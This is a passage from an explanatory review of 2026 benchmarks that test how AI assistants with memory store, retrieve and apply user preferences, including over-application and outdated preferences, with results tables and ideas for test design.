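| A-Mem | 35.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 |

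Uddin and colleagues also ran the four models with extended reasoning, which brings the total to 14 setups, including the six memory systems. Eleven of the 14 scored lower at recommending in the quarterly version than in the weekly one, though two of those lost less than a tenth of a point. The average for the six memory systems fell from 53.5 to 39.8, while the average for the eight setups that read the history directly barely changed, from 49.1 to 50.3.

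The longer histories didn't fit into the models' context windows, so the models never saw part of the text. The results therefore don't show that reading the history directly works better over a quarter. In PERMA, exceeding the window produced an obvious zero. In Memora, the models could still read some of the conversations and suggest a plausible film. Uddin and colleagues think the models picked up the user's general tastes from the remaining text. A run without any history would show how many of those 50 points a model can get from its default suggestions.

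Results on the remembering task, where a plausible guess gets less credit, support this reading. All 14 setups scored lower in the quarterly version than in the weekly one. Memobase fell from 43.6 to 15.2, and GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning from 25.3 to 23.4. Recommendations can therefore look steady even as the assistant has access to less of what the user said.

The memory systems do get worse at recommending, but the cause is less clear. The quarterly version has more text, more preferences and more evidence to combine for each question. It also has more changed preferences, which are difficult for reasons other than distance. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 poor recommendations from their best memory system, taken from all three versions, and attributed 16 to outdated memories. A version with the same number of conversations but no changed preferences would show how much of the decline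 comes from the number of memories alone.

### When a longer history helps

In RealPref and PERMA's long version, the added text contains nothing about the user, so it can only make the task harder. In real life, a longer history also gives an assistant more evidence about the user. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this evidence helps.

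The JARVIS-Bench benchmark is based on 42 people who logged their meals, work, shopping, sleep and other daily events in a mobile app for 28 to 44 days, sometimes with photographs. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the models had to predict these answers from the logs. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

Zhang and colleagues tested 54 models under five conditions:

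- **No memory:** The model gets no information about the person.
- **Short trajectory:** It gets the first 14 days of the log.
- **Long trajectory:** It gets the whole log.
- **Persona memory:** It also gets a profile of the person.
- **Lifelong memory:** It also gets a deliberately vague summary of what the survey revealed.

On average, accuracy rose from 34.8% with no memory to 47.2% with the whole log, and the profile added another 3.5 points. Weeks of behaviour therefore helped more than the profile, but the models already had the log when they received the profile, which may have repeated much of what they could infer. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 55.0% with the whole log and 73.2% with everything.

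The first two weeks of logs may provide much of the benefit. On the questions that Zhang and colleagues rated very hard, 14 days of logs raised accuracy from roughly 34% to about 56%. With everything provided in the last condition, accuracy reached about 66%. But they had deliberately placed clues for these questions in the log, so real preferences may take longer to show.

Only about half of the events in the logs are real. People log unevenly, so Zhang and colleagues had language models fill the gaps with invented events, some of which hinted at the person's survey answers. Participants reviewed a sample of these events, and Zhang and colleagues dropped anyone who didn't confirm that the result resembled their life. When they removed the invented events and gave four models all the real entries, accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points. For some models, a large part of the gain from a longer history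 may come from the hints in the invented events.

More evidence didn't help every model. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smallest, did badly when given the whole log. The benefit of a longer history depends on whether the model can pick out what matters in it.

JARVIS-Bench can also be used to study the effect of events from unrelated areas of life. Zhang and colleagues gave three GPT-5 models only the leisure events, and accuracy on leisure questions was 20.8 points higher than with no history. Removing only the leisure events from the full log lowered accuracy on these questions by 12.8 points. Leisure events thus improved accuracy by eight points less when the models also had the rest of the log. The other events may have supplied some of the same information, such as a shopping trip that reveals a hobby, or they may have distracted the models. Comparing accuracy on leisure questions with the full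 log and with leisure events alone would distinguish these explanations, because distraction would make accuracy lower with the full log.

The benchmark tests whether models can infer a preference when asked about it directly, so it can't show whether they would use it unprompted. A tester could turn the survey answers into tasks that don't mention the preference. If someone's answers show that they avoid crowds, for example, the tester could ask for weekend plans after 14 days of the log and again after the whole log. Asking the survey question at both points as well would show whether the extra weeks helped the model learn the preference, use it, or both.

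## Finding whether storage, retrieval or use has failed

An assistant that recommends jazz clubs to a user who dislikes jazz may have failed to store that preference, failed to retrieve it when the user asked about New Orleans, or retrieved it but not used it. The reply looks the same in all three cases, but each fault needs a different fix.

In MemPABench, the benchmark about how users like to be helped, Li and colleagues separate acquiring a preference, selecting it and acting on it. Selecting combines a search with a decision, so it helps to split it in two. That gives four links between the user's remark and a fitting reply:

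| Link | What has to happen | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | The memory system keeps the preference | Look for it in the stored memories |
| Retrieved | It reaches the model along with the request | Save the final prompt and look for it there |
| Chosen | The model decides that it applies and what it calls for | Have the model record its decision separately from its reply |
| Carried out | The reply does what the model decided | Have a judge compare the reply with the preference |

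When one stage fails, testers can't tell whether the later stages would have worked. If the system never stored a user's dislike of jazz, for example, they can't tell whether the model would have used it. Testers should therefore report the failures at each stage as a share of the cases that reached that stage.

### A floor and a ceiling

Two extra runs narrow down the fault before anyone reads the logs. In the no-memory condition, the assistant gets the request without any user history, so any correct answers come from guessing or default behavior. In the oracle condition, the tester gives the assistant the correct preference along with the request, so memory can't be the cause of a failure. Memory can affect the assistant's score only within the range between these two results.

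Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMEMGYM*, turn this range into a memory score:

memory score = (accuracy − random guessing) ÷ (oracle accuracy − random guessing)

A memory score of 0 means the assistant did no better than guessing, and 1 means it did as well as it would with perfect memory. Every model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly with the oracle. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.336 when working from its own conversations.

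The formula uses random guessing as its floor, so it gives models credit for correct answers that come from their default behavior rather than from memory. The same would happen in PERMA's multiple-choice test. In MemPABench, models were right 49.6% of the time without memory and 99.0% of the time with the oracle, so the formula would give an assistant with no memory a score of 0.08. Using the no-memory result as the floor would lower that score to 0.

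An oracle can also help the model in ways other than supplying a missing memory. MemPABench's version gives the model the exact setting the user wants and a definition of it, so the model doesn't have to interpret the user's past reactions or choose between several memories. AMemGym's version labels the information "relevant", which reminds the model to use it.

A tester can find out why a model fails to apply a preference by giving it more help in steps. The model first gets only the conversation that revealed the preference, then a plain statement of the preference among other notes about the user, and finally that statement alone. If it fails with the conversation but succeeds with the statement among other notes, it probably had trouble inferring the preference. If it succeeds only with the statement alone, the other notes interfered.

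### Scoring the retrieved text

PERMA has two scores for what a memory system passes to the model. The first, BERT-F1, measures how closely the retrieved text matches the original conversations containing the relevant preferences. It uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs each word with the closest one in the other text. Precision (P) is how well the retrieved words match the original, and recall (R) is how well the retrieved text covers the original's words. The score is 2PR ÷ (P + R).

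For the second, the Memory Score, an LLM judge rates whether the retrieved text covers what the task needs, is accurate and agrees with the user's preferences. The judge takes marks off for missing preferences and rewards short, relevant results.

These are the results for requests about a single area, without added noise:

| Memory arrangement | BERT-F1 | Memory Score | Tokens passed to the model | Multiple-choice accuracy |
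|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 0.859 | 1.89 | 929 | 70.2% |
| MemOS | 0.830 | 2.27 | 709 | 81.1% |
| EverMemOS | 0.827 | 2.08 | 3,231 | 72.8% |
| Supermemory | 0.799 | 1.84 | 94 | 65.5% |
| LightMem | 0.792 | 1.83 | 297 | 65.7% |
| Mem0 | 0.781 | 1.91 | 340 | 68.6% |
| Memobase | 0.781 | 1.86 | 1,033 | 73.3% |

RAG had the best text overlap but scored 11 points lower than MemOS in accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that RAG finds most of the key information but returns it in disconnected fragments, which the model has to piece together.

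The overlap score also favours RAG because RAG copies passages word for word from the conversations that the score uses as its reference. A system that condenses a long exchange about hotels into "prefers Hyatt, wants a pool" scores lower, even though it keeps the relevant preferences. A copied passage about a trip to Italy can score highly without naming any hotel chain.

Across the seven arrangements, the ranking by overlap has a correlation of only 0.23 with the ranking by multiple-choice accuracy, compared with 0.71 for the Memory Score. Both are weakly correlated with the quality of first replies in PERMA's simulated conversations, at 0.04 for overlap and 0.18 for the Memory Score. Seven arrangements are too few for firm conclusions about these correlations, but a high retrieval score doesn't guarantee a good reply.

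The Memory Score is more useful for locating a fault in one system. Memobase's and Mem0's scores dropped sharply at PERMA's last checkpoint, after sessions on other subjects. The retrieved text had become worse, so the fault was not only in the model that wrote the replies.

Changing the number of retrieved items is another way to locate the fault. Liu and colleagues raised it from 10 to 20 on requests that combined several areas. RAG improved considerably, which suggests that some of the missing details had been just outside its top ten. Most memory systems got worse, probably because the extra memories distracted the model.

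A tester can also list the preferences that a good reply needs instead of using a general score. For the hotel in Rome, these would include the chains, the star rating and the pool. The tester can then check which of them appear in the retrieved text to see what the model had to work with.

### Histories that the assistant helps to create

PERMA gives every assistant the same prewritten conversation history. In real use, an assistant's questions and mistakes affect what the user says next. An on-policy history includes this effect because the tested assistant holds the conversations itself.

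AMemGym creates such histories with 20 simulated users. Each user has ten questions whose best answer depends on two facts about the user. For example, advice on mentoring young women depends on what the mentoring is for and whether it takes place in small groups or workshops. The facts change over time, and the assistant answers all ten questions at 11 points in the history, choosing one of four to seven options each time.

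Cheng and colleagues ran each assistant twice, once with its own conversations and once with conversations that GPT-4.1 had held. Among the ten setups that used GPT-4.1-mini as the backbone, the one that ranked first with its own conversations had a memory score of 0.291. With GPT-4.1's conversations, it scored 0.253 and ranked fourth. Plain RAG rose from eighth to sixth.

The type of history also affected which settings looked best. One memory program did better with 30 retrieved memories than with 10 when it used its own conversations (0.291 against 0.275), but better with 10 when it used GPT-4.1's (0.273 against 0.253). A developer who relied on GPT-4.1's conversations would have chosen 10, the worse setting for the program's own conversations.

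Models that read the whole history were less affected. Most of their scores moved by 0.015 or less, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 0.269 to 0.204. Chance is unlikely to explain this drop, because the standard deviation of its score over five runs was only 0.010.

The two rankings of the ten setups still correlate at 0.79, so a history written in advance is good enough for a rough comparison but risky for choosing between similar setups.

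AMemGym may understate the problem. Its simulated users reveal the important facts in fixed opening messages and are instructed not to reveal any more of them later in the conversation. An assistant that asks good questions therefore learns nothing more that would help it on the test, whereas it might learn more from a real person.

The problem is greatest for preferences about the assistant's own behaviour. A user can object to an unprompted reminder only if the assistant sends one. A history written in advance may include complaints about things the tested assistant would never do and omit reactions to things it does often.

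On-policy histories make assistants harder to compare because each works from different evidence. One may score higher because its memory is better or because its user happened to say more. Testers can separate these explanations by having each memory system also process the other's conversations. Simulating the user adds little to the cost. With GPT-4.1 in both roles, it cost about $0.17 per user, while running the assistant cost about $13.

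### Splitting errors into writing, reading and use

AMemGym also tries to identify which link failed. At each of the 11 points, it asks the assistant directly about every fact, such as the format of the mentoring. Cheng and colleagues then sort the wrong answers into three groups:

- **Use failure:** The assistant knew all the facts it needed but still chose the wrong answer.
- **Writing failure:** It was missing a fact, and it had not known that fact at the check closest to when the user revealed it.
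- **Reading failure:** It had known the fact at that earlier check but could no longer supply it.

For an assistant that kept short notes in its context, writing failures accounted for 29.3% of all answers, reading failures for 24.2% and use failures for 11.8%. Use failures were the least common, but the assistant had all the facts it needed in only 46.5% of cases, and it answered about a quarter of those incorrectly.

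In another experiment, the assistant used feedback about its answers to rewrite its own instructions on what to record. Writing failures fell to 26.3%, while use failures rose to 13.6%. Use failures rose mainly because more cases reached that last stage, where the failure rate increased only slightly, from 25% to 27%.

The three labels don't always separate the failures correctly. A recall question about the format of the mentoring includes the topic that the memory system has to search for. The system may find the fact for that question but miss it for the original request, as happened with some of the memories in the group-chat study by Hu and colleagues. AMemGym then counts a retrieval problem as a use failure.

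Writing failures can also be search problems. RAG stores every message word for word, yet it still had writing failures. Changing how many memories a system retrieved affected writing failures more than any other category, although that setting doesn't affect what the system stores.

AMemGym's questions also remind the model to consider "my current relevant preferences", so its count of use failures misses cases where the model would have failed without that reminder. Checking the stored memories and the saved prompt, as in the table of four links, avoids the first two problems, and removing the reminder fixes the third.

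### MemPABench's four users and 99 sessions

MemPABench, from October 2026, tests whether assistants learn 14 preferences about how users want to be helped. These cover the assistant's tone and level of detail, how much of its reasoning it shows, how much it does without permission, and how it asks for missing information. Ten of the preferences have two possible settings and four have three. For each preference, each of the four simulated users has one setting for work and one for private life, for a total of 28 settings per user.

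Each user's history has 99 sessions over four simulated months. In 94 of them, the assistant carries out tasks live, using 83 software tools for things like email, calendars and bookings. The user reveals preferences by reacting to what the assistant does, for example by objecting when it texts someone without asking.

The other five sessions are scripted, and each changes one preference. For example, the assistant handles three errands in one reply and a cheap flight doesn't get booked, so the user asks it to take one item at a time from now on. The wording of these events is the same for every assistant.

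A probe is a new short task that depends on one of the 28 settings. The assistant starts each probe with its memory but none of the earlier conversations, and Li and colleagues discarded any changes afterwards so that probes couldn't affect each other. They ran each probe three times.

At the key moment, the assistant has to call a software tool named after the preference, such as "autonomy level", and pick a setting. A separate program then helps apply that choice, for instance by holding an email until the user approves it. This program has no information about which setting is right, so it can't correct a mistake.

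The recorded choice lets Li and colleagues score the decision separately from the reply. But it also makes the test easier, because the assistant can see from the tool which preference is relevant. In ordinary use, the assistant would have to notice that itself.

Li and colleagues tested four backbone models: GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They combined each with a notes file that the model always reads in full and with three systems that search for memories: RAG, Mem0 and MemOS. The table shows averages over the four models. In the last column, a changed preference counts only if the assistant chose correctly both before and after the change.

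| Condition | Correct setting | Correct before and after a change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| RAG | 49.9% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Notes file | 59.2% | 25.4% |
| Oracle | 99.0% | 98.3% |

Assistants using the three search-based systems were no better at choosing settings than assistants with no memory. The notes file helped, but only about a fifth as much as the oracle did. It also led assistants to carry preferences over between work and private life.

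The 95% interval for the notes file's gain is 3.9 to 15.6 points, but this treats the four users as fixed. The gain was about 20 points for one user and less than five for two others, so a different set of users could give a noticeably different average.

A more capable backbone model didn't improve accuracy. Averaged over the four memory systems, GPT-5.6-Sol chose correctly 49.8% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B did so 56.0% of the time.

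### Why the search missed the preferences

To see why the search-based systems failed, Li and colleagues examined the inputs the model received in a sample of probes. Two Claude Opus 5.5 readers judged each input without knowing which memory system or backbone it came from. An applicable preference appeared in 7 of 334 inputs from the three search-based systems and in 60 of 111 from the notes file. Most of the search-based inputs contained only facts about earlier tasks, such as what the assistant had done, when and for whom.

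RAG stores every message, so it must have failed to retrieve the preferences. Mem0 and MemOS choose what to store, so Li and colleagues checked the systems' stored memories for two of the probes. The preference was there both times, but neither system retrieved it. Two probes are too few to show how often these systems fail to store a preference.

In one case, the assistant had to decide whether to contact a user unprompted about a work matter. The user had earlier objected to an unprompted reminder. RAG retrieved the old reminder but not the objection, and Mem0 and MemOS returned other events. With all three systems, the assistant chose to contact the user. With the notes file, which contained the objection, it correctly stayed silent.

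These systems search with the user's latest message and return the ten closest matches. A message about a meeting resembles earlier messages about meetings more than it resembles "please don't remind me", which mentions neither the meeting nor the people involved. Most preferences came up in only three of the 94 live sessions, so the search has to pick out the few messages that express one from many about similar tasks.

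PERMA's requests are usually about the same subject as the preference, as with the hotel in Rome. This may explain why similar systems did well on PERMA, though its answers are also easier to guess.

A tester can check whether the search was badly worded by rerunning it with a question such as "How does this user feel about reminders?" If the preference now appears, the system stored it properly but searched for the wrong thing. The tester can also try retrieving the messages around each match. With those included, RAG might have returned the objection along with the reminder.

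Retrieval doesn't explain all of the notes file's errors. If models did as well as they would without memory whenever the file lacked an applicable preference, their 59.2% overall accuracy implies about 67% accuracy when the preference was present. The oracle's 99% is much higher, which suggests that a preference is much harder to apply when it sits among many other notes. A tester could replace this rough estimate with a measurement by reporting accuracy separately for inputs with and without the preference.

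### Knowing the preference but not following it

The last link can fail even when the assistant has chosen the right setting. In MemPABench, an LLM judge scores from 1 to 5 how well the reply and the assistant's actions fit what the user wants, without seeing which setting the assistant chose. Li and colleagues count a score of 4 or 5 as a pass. With the oracle, these five settings had the lowest pass rates among probes where the assistant had chosen correctly:

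| What the user wants | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| An answer without the reasoning behind it | 38% |
| A short answer with at most one supporting point | 50% |
| Questions about missing details, one per turn | 61% |
| Questions about all missing details at once, before the assistant acts | 74% |
| One recommendation, with no alternatives | 77% |

The five settings had a pass rate of 60%, compared with 95% for the other 25. Some of this gap is inevitable, because Li and colleagues grouped the settings by their results. But the failures have a clear pattern. The models' responses include too much, and they contain guesses where they should contain questions.

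For example, HY4-Preview chose to leave out its reasoning but then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. Another user wanted the assistant to ask for missing details one at a time. The same model chose that setting but then guessed when the user would arrive at a shop and put the visit in the calendar.

Some of the failures depend on a strict rule. When asked to recommend a single desk lamp, HY4-Preview recommended one but explained its choice by comparing it with another lamp. The judge gave this the lowest score because the rule forbade even mentioning an alternative. The simulated user complained about the comparison, though many people would find it helpful.

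The failures match the models' default behavior. Without memory, GPT-5.6-Sol chose detailed answers every time, and all four models chose to show their reasoning at least 96% of the time. For the five hardest settings, the oracle raised the share of correct choices from 33% to 96%, but the share of replies that passed rose only from 24% to 59%. Better storage or search can't close the remaining gap, because the models had already been given the right preference. Developers would have to change these defaults through training or check each reply before the user sees it.

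## Testing whether the assistant leaves a preference unused when it should

An assistant can also fail by over-applying a preference, which means using it where it is irrelevant, outdated or inappropriate. A test that includes only requests where the preference applies can't detect this. Such a test even rewards over-application, because an assistant that applies every preference it remembers will rarely miss a relevant one.

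Suppose two assistants each answer 100 requests where a preference applies and 100 where it doesn't. The figures are invented.

| Assistant | Uses the preference when it applies | Uses it when it doesn't | Right on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 50% |
| Selective | 85 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 85% |

On the first 100 requests, the indiscriminate assistant scores ten points higher. An assistant that never used a preference would also be right on half of the 200 requests, so it would have the same overall average as one that always used them. The two separate rates would distinguish them.

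In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) counted no items among PrefEval's 3,000 where the assistant should ignore the user's preference. In their own benchmark, RPEval, the assistant should ignore it in 5,012 of 8,255 items.

### Changing only the situation

*PairPref* has 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the user likes mouth-numbingly hot food and asks, "What should I order?" The preference should guide the answer when the user is ordering a bowl just for themselves, but not when they are sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

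The preference is in the model's input along with 15 other memories, so the model doesn't have to search for it. The model first chooses among four replies, which are the same in both situations. One follows the preference (a hot pot with extra chillies), two leave it unused, and one answers a different question. In a separate test, the model writes its own reply.

| Model | Chose the preference when it fitted | Chose it when it didn't | Both choices right | Used it in both written replies | Both written replies right |
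|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
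| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 chose the preference equally often when it fitted, so they would have scored the same on a test of use alone. But Grok 4.6 also chose it in more than half of the situations where it didn't fit, three times as often as GLM-5.3.

The multiple-choice scores depend a good deal on how the situations and options are worded. Five of the models also took the test without stored memories. They still picked the preference-based reply 30–40% of the time when it fitted and 2–3% of the time when it didn't. The gap between these rates was more than half as large as the gap with memories.

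In written replies, the models used the preference in both situations most of the time. Even on pairs where a model chose correctly both times, it used the preference in both written replies at least 72% of the time. Choosing may be easier because the options show that the preference can be set aside.

Scoring may also account for part of the difference. In multiple choice, choosing a medium-spicy hot pot counts as leaving the user's love of very spicy food unused. In a written reply, the judge counts even implicit reliance on the preference as use, so recommending the same dish might fail. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and nobody checked its scores for the written replies against human scores. The written scores also leave out pairs in which a model hedged, for instance by recommending one dish for eating alone and another for company.

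One of the failures is debatable. A user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and get coffee elsewhere. The judge failed the reply because it didn't work within the user's credit. But someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might prefer doing that to drinking coffee from the urn.

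### Writing to someone else

*BenchPreS* tests assistants on messages to third parties, such as a letter to a bank loan officer or a tax agent. The recipient has no reason to care that the user enjoys jokes and likes the nickname "Rambo". The benchmark combines ten invented users with 39 pairs of recipient and task. Each user has five preferences, which cover role, format, tone, emojis or similar markers, and nickname. On average, 3.3 of the five don't suit a given message.

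It reports two rates:

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences the message reflects ÷ all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences the message reflects ÷ all suitable preferences

A good assistant scores low on the first rate and high on the second. The table shows results for four models with an ordinary memory prompt and with an added instruction to apply only the preferences that suit the task.

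| Model | Misapplied, ordinary prompt | Applied appropriately, ordinary prompt | Misapplied, added instruction | Applied appropriately, added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

Every model could list all the user's preferences when asked, so memory wasn't the problem. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. The average score of its messages for completing the task fell from 4.86 out of 5 without the preferences in memory to 3.75 with them.

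The paper concludes that models that apply suitable preferences more often also misapply preferences more often. Mistral 7B fits this pattern, with low rates of both (38.5% and 49.8%), as does a comparison in which turning on extended reasoning raised both rates. But the four models in the table applied suitable preferences almost equally often, while their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86%. A model can therefore misapply preferences less often without applying suitable ones much less often.

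The instruction also changed how the four models ranked by the gap between the two rates. Gemini 3 Pro went from last to first as its gap grew from 2 to 72 points. A tester who used only one of these prompts would have misjudged how the models behave with the other.

*PairPref* gave models a similar instruction, that a preference can be true without being applicable, but it helped less. In multiple choice, Claude Opus 5 chose the preference less often both when it didn't fit (11.5% to 3.6%) and when it did (76.4% to 67.6%), so it became more cautious but not more selective. In written replies, the share of pairs where GPT-6 Astra got both right rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got slightly worse. A plausible reason for the difference is that models can already recognize that jokes don't belong in a loan application and only need a prompt to act on it, whereas in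 *PairPref* they have to work out from a few details that somebody else can't eat the food.

### Ignoring, supporting or leading

A preference can also matter a little without deciding the answer, so RPEval has three labels. When planning a family trip, the assistant should ignore the user's taste for horror films. When recommending a restaurant, it can consider that the user likes spicy food, though other suggestions would be fine too. If the user is vegetarian, that should decide the recommendation, because a steakhouse would be a serious mistake.

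Feng, Gan and colleagues gave models a request and one preference and asked which label applied. The prompt told the models to judge whether the preference was relevant. The table shows how often the models and a group of people gave the expected label.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
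| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

When several preferences were given at once, people labelled all of them correctly for 73% of requests, and no model did so for more than 6%. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The smallest model in the table did worst, although Feng, Gan and colleagues argue that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences.

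RPEval also sorts errors in written replies. If a preference should only support the answer, a reply that covers nothing else is too narrow. If the assistant should ignore the preference, adding suggestions based on it wastes the user's time. Both errors were common, but models rarely neglected a relevant preference. In PrefEval, models usually did neglect it, which may be because PrefEval puts thousands of tokens of other conversation between the preference and the request, while RPEval puts them right next to each other.

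Feng, Gan and colleagues also tried to make models more selective. Their method, RP-Reasoner, has the model work out how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference used, then compare that with the actual wording. In cases that a commercial assistant had handled badly, RP-Reasoner treated every preference correctly 73% of the time, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt. A plain instruction to judge relevance lowered the figure to 13%.

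RP-Reasoner may have trouble with uncued tasks. Someone who expects the assistant to remember that they dislike jazz has no reason to mention it, so their silence is weak evidence that they want the assistant to ignore that preference.

### Carrying a preference from home to work

MemPABench, the benchmark about how users like to be helped, shows how a memory system can cause over-application. Each of its 56 cases pairs one user with one preference, and in 18 of them the user wants one thing at work and another in private life. Li and colleagues gave credit for each of these 18 cases only if the assistant chose correctly in both contexts, so an assistant that always behaves the same way scores zero on them.

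With the notes file, assistants got both contexts right in 14.4% of these cases, compared with 21.8% without any memory. In 26.9%, they applied one context's setting to both. This problem wasn't visible in overall accuracy, which was higher with the notes file.

One user asked the assistant, in a private conversation, to handle one task at a time, and the notes file recorded this as a general rule. At work, the user wanted the assistant to organise several topics together. The notes recorded a later correction at work only as a narrow exception for closely related items. Three of the four models kept to one task at a time in every repeat of the work probe. The assistant had remembered the preference but not where it applied, a fault testers can look for by checking whether each stored preference includes its context.

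The comparison with no memory is less certain than it looks because it covers only 18 cases from four users. The effect also varied by model. With HY4-Preview, the notes file made no difference to the share of cases where the model was right in both contexts.

### When life changes the preference

A preference can also stop applying because the user has changed. The easier case is when the user says so, as in MemPABench's scripted events. With the notes file, assistants got 25.4% of changed preferences right both before and after the change, up from 11.2% without it, even though the file made the distinction between work and private life less clear.

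Recognizing that a preference no longer applies is harder when the user mentions only the event that changed it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six months of generated conversations for each of 360 invented users. Now and then, a life event changes some of a user's preferences. The user talks about the event without stating the new preferences, though later conversations may reveal them.

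The benchmark has 4,245 questions, and 59% of them concern a preference that has changed. For each question, the model picks one of five replies. When the history contains the old preference, one of the wrong replies matches it, so a tester can see when a model is still following the old preference.

In one example, a restaurant owner finds the assistant's stories comforting after a break-up in September. Over the next few weeks, her restaurant has a fire and she wins a heritage award. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a "confidence jolt". The expected reply is a three-step plan for the debate, while the reply based on her outdated preference tells a story about an advocate walking to City Hall. The example doesn't cleanly separate a changed preference from a different situation, because someone might want stories after a break-up and a plan before a debate without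 their preferences having changed.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which is possible because Li, Paranjape and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without the history. This selection makes the absolute scores hard to interpret.

When models answered wrongly, they chose the old preference slightly more often than chance. On average, 29.2% of wrong answers matched it, compared with the 25% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly, and all 25 models were above 25%. About 71% of wrong answers had nothing to do with the old preference, and accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Outdated preferences therefore explain only a small part of why the benchmark is hard.

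In a smaller experiment that isolates the failure better, Li, Paranjape and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. The models had often failed to infer the change even though they had all the evidence. GPT-6 Astra was still right only about half the time with the added sentence, so it had other difficulties too.

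Searching the history lowered scores on questions about changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and 42.2% with ten messages found by keyword search. The search found the conversation about the life event less often than a random selection of the same size would have. For example, a message about a fire doesn't resemble a question about debate nerves. Models also chose the old preference in 37–47% of their wrong answers with search, compared with about 30% with the full history.

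An assistant can also be too quick to assume that a preference has changed. To make the benchmark realistic, Li, Paranjape and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks and asked them to rate six related preferences before and after something new they had planned to do. Only 17.5% of these events were followed by a large shift in two to five of the six preferences. An assistant that dropped old preferences after every such event would usually be wrong. A test of whether an assistant recognizes changed preferences therefore also needs events that leave the preference unchanged.

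### Who decides what is appropriate

All these scores depend on someone's view of when a preference should apply. The benchmarks settle this in different ways.

*BenchPreS* keeps only clear cases. The team first left out settings such as negotiating with an ex-partner, where the right tone depends on the relationship. Three of the paper's authors then labelled each preference independently, and the team dropped the 5.7% on which they didn't all agree. Errors on the remaining cases are therefore hard to excuse, but the scores are weak evidence of how assistants handle cases where people disagree.

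In RPEval, a language model labels each item first, and two people then label it without seeing the model's label. Anyone who disagrees with the model reads its reasons and can then accept its label. If either person still disagrees, the item is dropped. People can therefore remove an item but can't correct its label, which biases the test towards the model's judgments. Feng, Gan and colleagues also warn that people who see a request and a preference side by side tend to assume that the assistant must use the preference.

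GPT-5.5 labeled PairPref's pairs, and other models checked the labels. Two people later judged 200 pairs, 107 of which the team had first reworded. The annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly on when the preference applied. They confirmed the original label for all 93 unchanged pairs but thought it should be reversed for 16 of the reworded ones. The rewording may have caused these disagreements, so they don't show that the tested versions were mislabeled. The annotators agreed less on what to recommend, choosing exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62% of situations.

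In these three benchmarks, someone other than the user decides what suits the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) also works this way. Its 12 annotators saw a user's profile and memories next to two replies and marked which reply was more over-personalised. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes such judgements as useful but imperfect, and argues that users should control when an assistant uses what it remembers.

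*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare two replies to their own past ChatGPT requests, one written with their memories and one without. When the prompt told the model to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the reply with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the prompt encouraged the model to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The team had picked pairs where the memories made a big difference, so the results may not hold for everyday replies.

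Users' judgments are also an imperfect standard. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later and preferred the same reply only 68% of the time. Users may also object to things that a test of preferences would miss. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), some people who used ChatGPT for software work welcomed its memory of the project but not of their personal lives. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) counts it as a failure when an assistant mentions a user's interest in cosmetic surgery while recommending a hotel, even if the hotel is a good choice.

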